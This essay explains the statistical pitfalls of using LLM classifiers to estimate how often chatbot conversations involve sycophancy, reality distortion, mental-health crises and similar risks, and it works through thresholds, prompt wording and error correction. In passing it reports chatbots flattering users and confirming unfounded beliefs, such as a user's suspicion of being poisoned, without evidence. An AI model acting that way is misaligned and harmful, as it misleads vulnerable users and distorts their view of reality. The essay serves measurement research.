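Sharma and colleagues think the rates of harm are probably a lower bound. People often act after a conversation ends and never return to describe what happened. When there's no clear evidence either way, the classifier is instructed to answer "unknown", which doesn't count as harm. Someone who has come to believe something false also has no reason to complain about it. User ratings support this last point. In a separate sample of rated conversations, those with signs of actualized reality distortion got a larger share of thumbs-up than average.

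This is a good argument that the study misses many cases, but the rates are a lower bound only if the cases it did find are real. The researchers refined the harm classifiers using just a handful of positive examples. They argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have produced many when they searched the larger dataset for those examples. That is somewhat reassuring, but if the classifier wrongly flagged even 10% of the 7,200 candidates as harmful, those errors alone would produce 720 cases.

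The classifier also has to decide whether a belief is false without being able to check. The instructions' examples of *severe* reality distortion potential include an AI that supports a user's suspicion that their husband is poisoning them. Confirming this without evidence is reckless, but a few such suspicions are true, and those users haven't had their view of reality distorted. The real rate of harm is probably well above 0.048%, since there are many ways to miss a case, but 0.048% isn't a guaranteed minimum.

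### When labels are one level off

To check Opus's ratings, a human labeller rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 ratings to compare. The paper reports that over 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of the human's, but only 260 (74%) matched exactly. Another 77 were one level off, and 13 were further off.

It is easy to be within one level of the correct rating on a four-level scale. Suppose a program rated every conversation in the main sample "mild" for reality distortion. If Opus's ratings are correct, the program would be off by more than one level only on the 0.076% of conversations that are severe, so it would be within one level more than 99.9% of the time. It would also report that 100% of conversations have mild reality distortion potential and that none are severe.

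Errors of one level matter most for a rare top category, because the category just below it usually has many more cases. In the invented example below, the classifier rates 100,000 conversations and is never more than one level off. It rates 1% of the "none" cases as mild. It rates 10% of mild and moderate cases one level too high and another 10% one level too low, and it rates 10% of severe cases as moderate.

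| True level | Rated none | Rated mild | Rated moderate | Rated severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96,030 | 970 | 0 | 0 | 97,000 |
| Mild | 210 | 1,680 | 210 | 0 | 2,100 |
| Moderate | 0 | 88 | 704 | 88 | 880 |
| Severe | 0 | 0 | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 96,240 | 2,738 | 916 | 106 | 100,000 |

The classifier rates 106 cases as severe when only 20 are, even though over 98% of its ratings are exactly right and the rest are off by one level. The headline figure is therefore more than five times the true number. The count of moderate or severe cases is much closer, at 1,022 compared with a true count of 900, because confusing those two levels doesn't change their combined total.

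The invented numbers resemble those for action distortion, where Opus rated about 250 conversations severe and 12,900 moderate. If Opus had wrongly rated just 2% of the moderate cases as severe, that error would explain every severe case. The figure is about 10% for value judgements and 19% for reality distortion. The severe rate is therefore very sensitive to this kind of error for action distortion, and least sensitive for reality distortion. Action distortion was also one of the harder scales for the classifier when its ratings were compared with the human labeller's.

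The severe rates could be too low rather than too high, since Opus might just as easily rate severe cases as moderate. Finding out would require knowing how often it confuses those two levels in particular, which neither the exact-match rate nor the within-one rate measures.

The 50 conversations were also unrepresentative of ordinary traffic. They were all in English, they came from users who had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers deliberately included extra cases that an early classifier had rated severe. Including them was sensible, since a random 50 would probably have contained no severe cases, but it means the 74% can't be applied directly to the main sample, where nearly every conversation is an easy "none". Only one person labelled the conversations, so we can't tell how often two people would have agreed. Sharma and colleagues caution against treating their rates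 as precise.

### What the screening step misses

Opus did not rate the conversations that Haiku screened out, so any cases among them count as "none". To measure this loss, the researchers ran both models on 5,000 conversations from the user feedback data. Haiku screened out about 12% of the conversations that Opus rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

If the loss were the same in the main sample, correcting for it would raise the rate of moderate or severe reality distortion potential from 0.48% to about 0.54%. That is small compared with the sixfold difference between counting only severe cases and including moderate ones. The severe rate would change even less, because Haiku missed fewer of the severe cases. It missed more of the mild ones, so the "mild or worse" column is probably the most understated.

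But the loss may not be the same. Haiku screened out 78% of the feedback conversations and almost 93% of the main sample, so ordinary traffic has a different mix. In the main sample it dropped about 1.39 million conversations. If one in a thousand of those had moderate or severe reality distortion potential, the additional 1,390 cases would raise the rate by 19%. The researchers could test this by running Opus on a random sample of the dropped conversations from the same week. They would need a large sample, because 5,000 conversations at that rate would contain only about five cases.

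The 12% also measures only whether Haiku keeps the cases Opus would have flagged. If both models miss the same kind of case, such as a user who sounds calm and practical while describing a delusion, this test can't detect the error.

### Choosing a threshold and reporting it

Researchers can avoid much of this trouble by publishing the rate at every level, with the number of cases. Readers can then work out the figure for any threshold and see how much the choice matters. The Anthropic summary does this in its chart, although its text gives the severe rates first. Some coverage also included the milder cases, including an article on the technology news site The Decoder, which reported the severe rates and then the milder cases, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations.

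If there's room for only one number, "moderate or severe" is often a better choice than "severe", because it's less sensitive to one-level errors. Sharma and colleagues use it when they compare subjects and track changes over time. But like a wide category boundary, it can hide a rise in the worst cases.

The levels should also depend as far as possible on words a reader could point to in the transcript. The instructions for authority projection come close to this. A user who says "I trust your judgment over mine" counts, but one who only asks for advice twenty times doesn't. The rules for reality distortion rely much more on the classifier's judgement, and their message counts are "illustrative". The line between moderate and severe seems hard to apply consistently. Anthropic's summary gives a self-diagnosis that Claude confirms without caveats as an example of severe reality distortion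 potential, while the instructions class overconfident agreement that a user may have ADHD as moderate.

Even when the definition is clearly worded, someone still has to check that the cases at each level fit it. Among the 539 conversations rated as moderate or severe authority projection, the second most common pattern was users treating the *AI* as the servant, which should be rated "none" under the explicit instructions. Some of these conversations were about code and contained comments like "Problem solved, my master". The classifier apparently matched words such as "master" without distinguishing who was in charge.

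Finally, researchers should state what each severity level is supposed to trigger, since the right threshold depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a severe rating makes Claude suggest talking to a doctor, a false alarm is a minor annoyance and the threshold can be fairly low. If it leads an employee to read the conversation, a false alarm invades someone's privacy, so a higher threshold makes sense. Mild flattery calls for neither response, but a company could still use those cases to find out whether its next model flatters people less.

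The right response also depends on the scale. Sharma and colleagues argue that in an acute crisis, a person's safety should come before their autonomy. A severe vulnerability rating could therefore call for directive help that would be a warning sign in a conversation about which job to take. If a company would respond to moderate and severe cases in the same way, it could merge the two levels, and confusing them would no longer matter.

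## Writing the question the classifier answers

Researchers define the category boundary and the severity threshold, but an LLM classifier works only from the question they give it. The same definition can therefore produce different counts depending on the question's wording, the answers it allows, the model, and how much text the model reads at once.

### How a definition becomes a label

Tamkin and colleagues published the prompts behind the 2024 version of Anthropic Insights. The system pastes a conversation into a prompt, adds a question, and tells Claude what form the answer must take. Before the 2024 US elections, for example, Anthropic used a yes-or-no question to find conversations about US politics or voting, "even if only loosely". Those four words broaden the category, so it probably includes a joke about a senator in someone's short story, which it might otherwise exclude.

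Another prompt had Claude rate how concerning a conversation was from 1 to 5, with a short description and an example for each level. The example for level 4 was conversations "involving potential self-harm or harmful ideation". A model that applied this literally could give the same rating to a user in danger and a student writing about self-harm statistics. When a question is ambiguous, the rating depends on what the model learned in training about words like "concerning", and another model may rate the same conversation differently.

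*Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models follow a written definition. Three models labeled the same texts under competing published definitions of six concepts, including protest and hate speech. As a control, the study also reworded some definitions without changing the rules. Switching to a different definition changed 1.8 to 7 times as many labels as rewording did, so the models were using the definitions and not relying only on what they had already learned about each concept.

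The models didn't apply the definitions perfectly. Two definitions of assassination differed only in that one required the victim to die, so any text that met the stricter definition also met the looser one. But 4.5% to 9.6% of the texts that the models accepted under the stricter definition didn't get the same label under the looser one. Researchers can run this kind of check on private conversations because it doesn't require anyone to know the right answers.

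### Questions that find a problem in every conversation

In August 2026 Anthropic published the guidance it had written for the outside research groups that used its tool. One fault it describes is forced choice, in which a question requires a judgement about every conversation, so Claude makes one even when it has little evidence. In Anthropic's example, Claude is asked about the user's attitude to running and might decide that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes running, because reading is a stationary activity.

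Forced choice distorts results most when the question is about harm. Suppose Claude flatters the user in 50 of 1,000 conversations, and a researcher has Claude classify each one by answering, "How does the assistant flatter the user?" Claude will find something in all 1,000, even if it's only a "Good question!" at the start of a reply. Anthropic recommends adding an option such as "nothing notable", or using a separate classifier to pick out the relevant conversations first. The scales that Sharma and colleagues used to rate disempowerment all include "none", so forced choice doesn't inflate their figures.

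Models can also overuse a fallback option. *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), a test of how chatbots label Bengali social media posts, found that the chatbots put about 52% of posts in the category "Other" and labeled 95% as not hateful. The paper attributes this to models choosing a safe label when a post is ambiguous. Some of those posts must have been harmless, so the percentages don't show how many labels were wrong. But a researcher who adds a "nothing notable" option should check whether the classifier is choosing it for subtle cases.

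The tool's prompts also encourage Claude to name harm. They instruct it not to hesitate to describe harmful or sensitive topics, and in one prompt, names that clearly describe harmful behaviour are "slightly preferred". This makes sense for a safety team, which would rather review a few harmless conversations than miss a dangerous one. But for someone measuring prevalence, it's a bias towards catching more cases and accepting more false alarms.

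Anthropic adds that Claude tends to name a problem when asked to describe harms. It can label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice" and a correct answer without caveats "overconfidence". Other models may do this too. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) compared GPT-4o's ratings of how chatbots handled conversations about suicide risk with clinicians' ratings. In the most common disagreement, clinicians considered a reply best practice and GPT-4o rated it as having high potential for harm.

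### Why a cluster's size is a poor measure of prevalence

These problems get worse when the answers are free-text sentences that the system groups into clusters. To name a cluster, Claude reads a sample of its one- or two-sentence summaries and some from nearby clusters, without rereading the conversations. A few alarming summaries can therefore shape the name of a mostly ordinary cluster. The instruction to write a name that sets the cluster apart probably makes this more likely.

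Anthropic warns that a cluster's label can sound more severe than its typical conversation. If a cluster named "uncritical sycophancy" contains 2,000 conversations, and in 1,500 of them Claude was agreeing with users who were right, then only 500 are sycophantic, and reporting all 2,000 as sycophancy overstates the amount by a factor of four.

A cluster's size also depends on chance. Claude might summarise one conversation as "seeking reassurance after a breakup" and a similar one as "processing the end of a relationship", and the system might put them in different clusters. On another run it might put them together, doubling a cluster's size even though nobody's behaviour has changed. The system also merges clusters that are too small to meet its privacy rules, so a rare kind of risky use could end up in a cluster with something unrelated.

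Conversations that cover several topics cause a different error, because each conversation gets only one description. If someone asks about their taxes and then describes a panic attack, one of those topics drops out of the count. Tamkin and colleagues checked Claude's summaries by hand and found that those of long conversations sometimes left out requests, typically keeping the more harmful ones. Ordinary topics would then look rarer than they are, and a worrying topic that came up once could look like the main subject. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each topic avoids this, since the same conversation can be a "yes" for both taxes and panic attacks.

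In the 2024 tests on artificial conversations, the tool was less accurate on concerning topics (84%) than on ordinary ones (94%). These figures cover only topics, and Anthropic now says nobody should cite them to support clusters about the model's behaviour or the user's emotions. Topics are probably easier to classify than behaviour or emotions. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), three models sorted the same texts by subject and largely agreed on the five biggest categories.

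Anthropic removed one question from the results it gave a University of Oxford team because it strongly suspected that a misphrased prompt had produced misleading descriptions. Anthropic says its own teams deal with bad wording by revising their questions many times over several weeks. Outside groups couldn't do this because each round of revision would have needed another privacy review, so they practised on WildChat.

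That practice didn't catch every bad question, because people use Claude differently from the way people use AI in WildChat. Suppose researchers ask whether the user expresses strong negative emotion. On WildChat, they might notice that the question picks up dialogue from stories and add a rule to exclude fiction. On Claude, the same question might pick up programmers swearing at a bug, which the researchers had no reason to plan for.

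### Rewriting a bad question

Suppose a researcher wants to know how often people depend on a chatbot for company, and writes, "In what unhealthy way does the user depend on the chatbot?" She could improve the question in six steps.

1. **Allow the answer to be no.** The question assumes that every user is dependent. "Does the user depend on the chatbot in an unhealthy way?" doesn't.
2. **Replace the judgement with something a reader could point to.** Models may disagree about what is "unhealthy", but they can look for a statement: "Does the user say that they rely on the chatbot for company or comfort?"
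3. **Specify whose behaviour counts.** Otherwise, a mother who is worried about her son's chatbot habit could count as dependent herself. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a similar mistake, in which a classifier blamed an AI system for errors that it was only reporting from other AI systems.
4. **Exclude the likely lookalikes.** People say "I'd be lost without you" to a chatbot that has just fixed their spreadsheet.
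5. **Cover the whole conversation.** A user might mention being lonely only once, in a long exchange about recipes.
6. **Add a "can't tell" option and a rule for using it.** Without the rule, the model might choose this option whenever a case is difficult.

The question has now become:

> Does the user say, anywhere in this conversation, that they rely on the chatbot for company or comfort? Count only what they say about their own life, not fiction or other people. Don't count thanks, jokes, or reliance on the chatbot for work or study. Answer "yes", "no" or "can't tell". Use "can't tell" only if the user mentions relying on the chatbot but doesn't make clear what for.

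This version measures something narrower than the original. It will miss a man who talks to the chatbot for five hours every night and never mentions it, so the researcher should report the result as *stated* reliance. She could add a second question about behaviour, such as whether the user mentions cancelling plans to keep talking.

She would also need to check what the question flags in real use, because a good test result can be misleading. In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026) wrote six questions about how members of a software foundation justified their decisions in emails. In testing, the questions scored between 0.74 and 1.00 on F1, a measure that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. But when the researchers ran them on about 3,000 emails, between 8% and 54% of the positive labels were wrong. One likely reason is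 that the test set deliberately included extra positive cases, which left fewer chances for false alarms.

The worst question was about how mentors had affected a project. The model often gave a positive label when someone merely mentioned being a mentor. Dunivin and colleagues added a second prompt that had the model recheck each positive label against a list of known mistakes. This raised F1 for the two worst questions from 0.52 to 0.69 and from 0.55 to 0.79. Rechecking only the positives can't recover a case that the first question missed, so the method works best if the first question is broad.

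### When a classifier changes a study's conclusion

Even with a well-written question, researchers must choose a model and the exact phrasing. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such choices lead researchers to a wrong conclusion. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science studies with 18 models and various prompts, which produced 13 million labels. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether two political parties' manifestos differed, and compared the conclusions with the correct ones.

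The best models gave a wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, and small models for about half. Someone who wanted a particular result could usually get it. In 94.4% of cases where there was no real effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant result. A company that wanted to show that its new model flatters people less could try several classifiers and report only the one that showed this.

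These were 2025 models, and Baumann and colleagues found that more capable models carried less risk. The 31% also doesn't measure error in prevalence. If a classifier doubled the count of distressed users among both teenagers and adults, the prevalence figures would be badly wrong, but a researcher could still correctly conclude that distress was more common among teenagers.

### How far the count moves

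Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, measured the effect on prevalence directly. They gave seven models the same 3,000 tweets and the same definitions of offensive language and hate speech. They varied only whether they asked about the two categories together or separately, whether they gave the model one tweet or six at a time, and whether they also asked for its confidence. They ran each of the 12 resulting designs three times on every model.

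The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%. The table shows how the margin of error grows as it accounts for more of these choices.

| What the margin of error includes | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error only | ±1.5 points | ±1.7 points |
| Also differences between repeat runs | ±1.6 points | ±1.8 points |
| Also the design of the task | ±11.1 points | ±11.4 points |
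| Also the choice of model | ±12.8 points | ±17.7 points |

A study that reports only sampling error would give the first row, and labelling more tweets would shrink only that part of the uncertainty. The models tested included some weak ones, such as Llama 3.1 8B, so a researcher choosing among the best models of late 2026 might see a smaller spread. But Reiter and colleagues kept the wording constant, and changing it could have increased the spread.

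The evidence on prompt wording looks contradictory. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reworded one prompt in several ways meant to preserve its meaning. Rearranging the clauses shifted the labels by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with the other versions, although using synonyms made no significant difference. But *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer in which 100 very different wordings, one of them in Shakespearean prose, had minimal effect. Baumann and colleagues also found that the choice of prompt accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in the risk of a wrong conclusion.

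These results are compatible. The 100 wordings changed only the text around the task, and the experiment measured correlations. If a new wording made a model rate every text one point higher, the correlation would stay the same, but many more texts might cross a severity threshold. Baumann and colleagues' result means that no style of prompt was much safer than another. Different prompts could still give different answers, which is why it was so easy to get a desired result by trying a handful of them.

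*What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) found that rewording the question changed labels most in interpretive tasks, where the answer depends more on where the model sets the boundary between labels than on facts. Most questions about risky use are interpretive.

When the behaviour is rare, changing a small number of labels can also greatly change its reported share. In Mamaev and colleagues' data, switching between definitions of hate speech changed only 3% to 5% of labels on average, but the share that one model, Gemma, counted as hate speech ranged from 0.3% to 2.8%, a ninefold difference.

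**Answer options.** Mamaev and colleagues let the models answer "indeterminate" when a text lacked the facts that a definition required. Under one definition of protest, Gemma labeled 9.1% of texts as protests and 63.2% as indeterminate. A researcher who needs a yes or no for every text could report anything from 9.1% to 72.3%, depending on how many of the indeterminate texts she counts as protests.

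The choice of numbers on a rating scale can also skew the answers. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had models rate toxicity from −3 to 3 instead of 1 to 7, and the ratings came out too high. They think this is because the models treated zero as "neutral" rather than as the middle of the scale.

Researchers often put several texts in one prompt to save money, but this can change the results. In Reiter and colleagues' experiment, putting six tweets in one prompt lowered the share labelled offensive by 5.9 percentage points on average. It raised the share labelled hate speech for three models and lowered it for four, so no standard correction would work.

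Mamaev and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 up to 50 texts at a time. When asked to identify fake news from single sentences, the model often gave an entire batch the same label. When the researchers reran one batch with the same prompt, all 50 labels changed. The 600 sentences therefore provided about as much information as 12 independent ones. This was an extreme case, because the sentences didn't contain the facts the definitions required. Tweets and single sentences are also much shorter than most chats, so neither experiment shows how a classifier's answers change as a conversation gets longer.

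The reported share also depends on which model does the classifying. In Reiter and colleagues' data, the average share labelled as hate speech was 18.6% for GPT-5.4 and 39.8% for GPT-4o mini. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), three models classified the same 1,000 chatbot replies by whether the chatbot had chosen a sponsored option, and the share classified as sponsored choices was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on the model.

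The differences can be larger for behaviour that is harder to judge. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) used five models to look for made-up information in replies from two dental hygiene chatbots. GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 39% of one chatbot's replies, while Granite-4.2-30B flagged at most 7% of the same replies (it flagged 3.5% of the other chatbot's, and its two rates were at most 3.5 points apart). At least one other model agreed with 68% of GPT-6.1 Sol's flags, so they probably weren't all false alarms, and the more lenient models may have missed real errors.

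Disagreements like this are older than LLM classifiers, as the two toxicity detectors in the original *WildChat* paper show.

Two highly accurate models can still report very different rates for a rare behaviour. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten models judge whether answers to 600 difficult questions were correct, and the average accuracy was 96.5%. But the share of errors that came from accepting a wrong answer, rather than rejecting a right one, differed by up to 56 points between models. If two models are each wrong 3.5% of the time and differ by that much, the shares of answers they mark as correct will differ by about 4 points. That gap hardly matters for something true of half the items, but for a behaviour that occurs in 1% of conversations, it could be several times the true figure.

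A model can give different answers to the same question about the same text. *Jagged Judges* (2026) ran each prompt ten times with a setting that makes the model always choose the most likely next word, which should remove most of the randomness. Verdicts still changed 1.1% of the time for Claude 4.6 Opus and 11.7% for Grok-4.1 Reasoning. These changes mostly cancel out in a large sample, which is why repeat runs barely widened the margin of error in Reiter and colleagues' table.

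Repeating a run is therefore a weak test of a figure. In the study of suicide-risk conversations, agreement among five runs of the same model ranged from 0.92 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect, but agreement among four different models was 0.78. A researcher who only reruns her own classifier would see the higher agreement and might overestimate how reliable the result is.

### Why researchers use LLM classifiers anyway

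Human labellers are also sensitive to the set-up. Reiter and colleagues compared their results with earlier human labels of the same tweets, collected with five versions of the task. The standard deviation of the estimates was about 3 points across versions for the humans and about 5 points across comparable designs for the models, so replacing the models with people wouldn't have removed the problem.

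People also can't read enough conversations to measure rare behaviour. At two minutes each, reading the 1.5 million conversations in Sharma and colleagues' study would take one person about 25 years of full-time work. A team that read 1,000 of them would expect to find less than one case of severe reality distortion potential.

Automated labelling also exposes less private information. Tamkin and colleagues used another model to check 5,000 conversations for details that could identify a person or a small group. About 10% of the raw conversations contained such details, compared with 1.5% of Claude's summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions.

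LLM classifiers can also be more accurate than the automated tools they replace. On Vaugrante and Hagendorff's seven-point toxicity scale, the LLMs were off by 0.16 points on average, while two widely used detectors, Detoxify and Perspective, were off by 1.03 and 0.82.

Other researchers can rerun a published prompt on public conversations, with the same model or a different one, which they can't do with a human reader's judgement. But the same model may not stay available, because companies update and retire the ones they host. *aipsy-judge* (2026), a paper on judging the psychological safety of chatbots, argues for classifiers that researchers can keep on their own computers. The team had to drop one Google model before starting because a limit on requests made the study impractical. Models that anyone can download are easier to preserve. When Mamaev and colleagues reran Gemma on a second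 platform, it reproduced 99.25% of its labels for four of the six concepts.

Low costs also make it practical to measure how much the wording of the question changes the results. At the 2024 price of about $49 for 100,000 conversations, a researcher could try five wordings for less than $250 and publish the range of results. Paying people to label the same conversations five times would be far too expensive for most studies.

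## Checking the classifier and correcting the count

In a footnote, OpenAI compares its measurements to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Even a highly accurate test for such a disease may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in the same share of ChatGPT messages, 0.01%.

Suppose that exactly 0.01% of messages really contain such signs, and that a classifier has 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. A million messages would then divide up roughly like this:

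| | True cases | Non-cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 1,000 | 1,090 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 998,900 | 998,910 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The apparent rate is about 0.11%, eleven times the truth, and only 8% of the flags are correct.

The same classifier would give a good estimate for something more common. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show that any imperfect classifier has one true rate at which its false alarms and misses cancel out. It overstates lower rates and understates higher ones. For this classifier, the errors cancel out at about 1%, a hundred times the rate in the example.

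Misses have little effect on the apparent rate when the behaviour is this rare. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 60%, the apparent rate would drop only from 0.109% to 0.106%. If specificity fell from 99.9% to 99.8%, it would almost double. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. Because false alarms distort the rate more, they write their classifier's instructions to minimise these first, while keeping sensitivity above a set level. Their rule of thumb is to start correcting a figure once the false positive rate (100% minus specificity) reaches about a tenth of the measured rate.

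OpenAI's post doesn't say whether the 0.01% is a raw share of flagged messages or a corrected estimate. If it's a raw share, the classifier's specificity must be at least 99.985%, even allowing for rounding, because with a lower specificity, false alarms alone would have exceeded the reported share. Specificity that high doesn't show that the flags are right, because a program that flagged one message in 10,000 at random would have a specificity of 99.99%.

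### Working backwards from the flags

To correct a figure for these errors, write *θ* for the true rate, *p* for the apparent rate, *Se* for sensitivity and *Sp* for specificity. The flags consist of the true cases that the classifier caught and the non-cases that it flagged by mistake:

*p* = *Se* × *θ* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *θ*)

Solving for *θ* gives

*θ* = (*p* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. The numerator subtracts the false alarms that would occur if there were no true cases, and the denominator rescales the remainder. In the example above, the correction turns 0.109% back into 0.01%.

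The correction works there because we know the specificity exactly. If the researchers had measured it as 99.95% instead of 99.9%, the corrected rate would be 0.066%, more than six times too high. If they had measured it as 99.89%, the corrected rate would be slightly below zero.

Corrected rates sometimes fall below zero in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which checks whether chatbots recommend products that exist in a catalogue, applied the correction to four rates for a film dataset, and three came out negative. The specificity estimate for that dataset was based on only three labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative results to zero. Its classifier flagged 3 of 94 non-cases, so any apparent rate below 3.2% becomes zero. A corrected rate of zero therefore means that the flags could all be false alarms, but it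 doesn't show that the behaviour never happened.

The formula's denominator, Youden's *J*, is close to zero when a classifier does little better than guessing, and dividing by such a small number magnifies every other error. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that *J* can also change with the material. When one language model graded biology answers from two others, its *J* was 0.38 for the first and 0.09 for the second. Researchers who measure a classifier's error rates on WildChat and use them to correct a figure for Claude are assuming that the rates are the same for both.

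No formula can correct the count if the classifier flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated checks on customer-service agents, had one batch with no flags and notes that the true rate in that batch could have been almost anything.

The same paper warns against measuring sensitivity in one unit and the rate in another. This matters for OpenAI's figures because a classifier's error rates for users differ from its error rates for messages. If a classifier catches 60% of worrying messages and its misses are independent, it will catch 94% of users who send three such messages. False alarms build up in the same way. With a specificity of 99.9% per message, a person who sends 22 ordinary messages a week has a 2.2% chance of at least one false flag. That is about 30 times the 0.07% of weekly users for whom OpenAI reported possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a classifier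 that counts a user after a single flagged message would need a specificity far closer to 100%.

### Five answers from 370 conversations

McBain and colleagues published enough about their classifier for outsiders to try the correction. Two reviewers read 370 conversations and decided whether each was related to mental health, and a third settled the 22 on which they disagreed. Measured against these labels, the classifier had 87% sensitivity, 95% specificity and a positive predictive value of 67%. Its negative predictive value, the share of unflagged conversations that were not related to mental health, was 98%.

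The expansive definition, the upper end of the study's 23-fold gap, gave an apparent rate of 4.90%. The correction gives

(0.049 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.87 + 0.95 − 1) = −0.001

or about zero. If the classifier wrongly flags 5% of non-cases, it would flag about 31,000 of the 620,699 conversations even if nobody had mentioned mental health, and it flagged 30,394.

The positive predictive value gives a quite different estimate. If 67% of the flags are correct, 3.3% of all conversations are true cases that the classifier caught. Correcting for the 13% of true cases it misses raises the estimate to 3.8%.

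These answers conflict because the 370 conversations had a different mix from the whole collection. The article doesn't give the counts behind its percentages, but the percentages nearly determine them. If *π* is the share of true cases among the 370, the positive predictive value is

0.87*π* / (0.87*π* + 0.05(1 − *π*)) = 0.67

which gives *π* = 10.4%, or 38 to 39 conversations. The following counts fit all four published percentages:

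| | Mental health | Not mental health | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34 | 17 | 51 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 314 | 319 |
| Total | 39 | 331 | 370 |

The classifier flagged 51 conversations in the validation sample, or about 14%, compared with 4.90% of the collection. A simple random sample of the same size would have had about 18 flagged conversations, and would almost never have had 51 by chance.

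The article says the 370 conversations were randomly selected but doesn't say from which pool, which might already have contained more emotional conversations than usual. The validation could also have used a looser rule than the expansive definition, since reviewers answered yes or no to "mental health related", while the published count required a topicality score of at least 1.

Each possibility changes which percentages we can carry over to the full collection. Lee and colleagues compare the assumptions behind several corrections. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works if cases are more common in the validation sample than in the population, as long as the classifier's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. A positive predictive value doesn't carry over, because it depends on how common cases are. With the same 87% sensitivity and 95% specificity, it would be 67% when a tenth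 of conversations are cases but only 15% when a hundredth are.

That would normally support the answer of zero. But the Rogan–Gladen assumption fails if the non-cases in the sample are unusually difficult. If McBain and colleagues drew the 370 from conversations that mention feelings or illness, many of the non-cases would be stories about sad people or questions about medicines, which are easier to mistake for conversations about mental health than a request for Python code is. Specificity across the whole collection would then be higher than 95%. If they deliberately added flagged conversations to the sample, the 67% would still hold for the collection, but the 87% and 95% would not.

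| What is assumed to hold for the whole collection | True share |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity | About zero |
| The average gap between flags and human labels | 1.7% |
| Positive predictive value and sensitivity | 3.8% |
| Positive and negative predictive values | About 5% |
| The share of cases among the 370 | About 10.5% |

The last row is very unlikely under the expansive definition, because a classifier with 87% sensitivity would then have flagged at least 9% of the collection. Zero is also implausible, since people surely discuss mental health in some of 620,699 conversations on a free public site. A share of about 3% to 5% seems most likely to fit both facts, but the article doesn't contain enough information to rule out 1% or 2%.

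The yes-or-no label shows that the reviewers didn't test the conservative definition, so nobody checked whether the 1,317 conversations behind the 0.21% really had an identifiable person asking for help. The 95% can't apply to that definition anyway, because a classifier that flags only 0.21% of conversations can't wrongly flag 5% of all conversations.

### How many labels a rare figure needs

OpenAI reported signs of suicidal thoughts or intent in 0.05% of messages. For false alarms to make up no more than a tenth of a figure that size, the classifier can wrongly flag at most 0.005% of messages, so its specificity has to be above 99.995%.

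Showing that a classifier's false positive rate is below 0.005% takes a lot of reading. If the classifier makes no mistakes on *n* non-cases, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*, so *n* has to be about 60,000.

| Reported rate | Specificity needed | Non-cases to label, with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.5% | 600 |
| 2.9% | 99.71% | About 1,000 |
| 0.05% | 99.995% | 60,000 |
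| 0.01% | 99.999% | 300,000 |

Labeling 60,000 messages at a minute each would take one person about six months of full-time work, and a classifier that meets the standard could easily fail the test. If its real false positive rate were half the permitted level, it would have a 78% chance of producing at least one false positive in 60,000 messages, and a single false positive raises the number of labels needed to about 95,000.

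Measuring sensitivity requires true cases, and a random sample would need 200,000 messages to contain 100 of them. But a rough estimate of sensitivity is enough. If the classifier catches 90 of 100 known cases, the margin of error on its sensitivity is about 6 percentage points, which changes the corrected rate by about 7% of its value. Lee and colleagues' formula for dividing a fixed number of labels between true cases and non-cases gives about 45 non-cases for every true case here, assuming 90% sensitivity and 99.995% specificity.

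Most published validations are much smaller. For its 2025 study of affective use, Anthropic had three people label 11 conversations, resolve their disagreements and then label 100 conversations independently. Claude's labels matched theirs 84.3% of the time on the type of conversation, 93.9% on whether the conversation was content creation and 89.8% on whether Claude had pushed back.

This is decent evidence that Claude understood the categories much as people did, but it can't confirm the 2.9%. Even if all 100 conversations had been non-cases and Claude had made no mistakes on them, its true false positive rate could still have been 3%, which is enough to account for the whole figure.

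We also can't use the 84.3% agreement rate to correct the 2.9%. The agreement rate combines false alarms, misses and mix-ups between categories, and some of these don't affect the total. If Claude calls a coaching conversation "interpersonal advice", it disagrees with the human label but still correctly counts the conversation as affective. The 100 conversations also came from people who had opted in to sharing data, for example by submitting feedback or reporting a bug, so they may not represent ordinary traffic. If Claude wrongly labelled 15.7% of ordinary conversations as affective, Anthropic would have reported far more than 2.9%, so the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic must be lower.

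### Labelling the flags and the near misses

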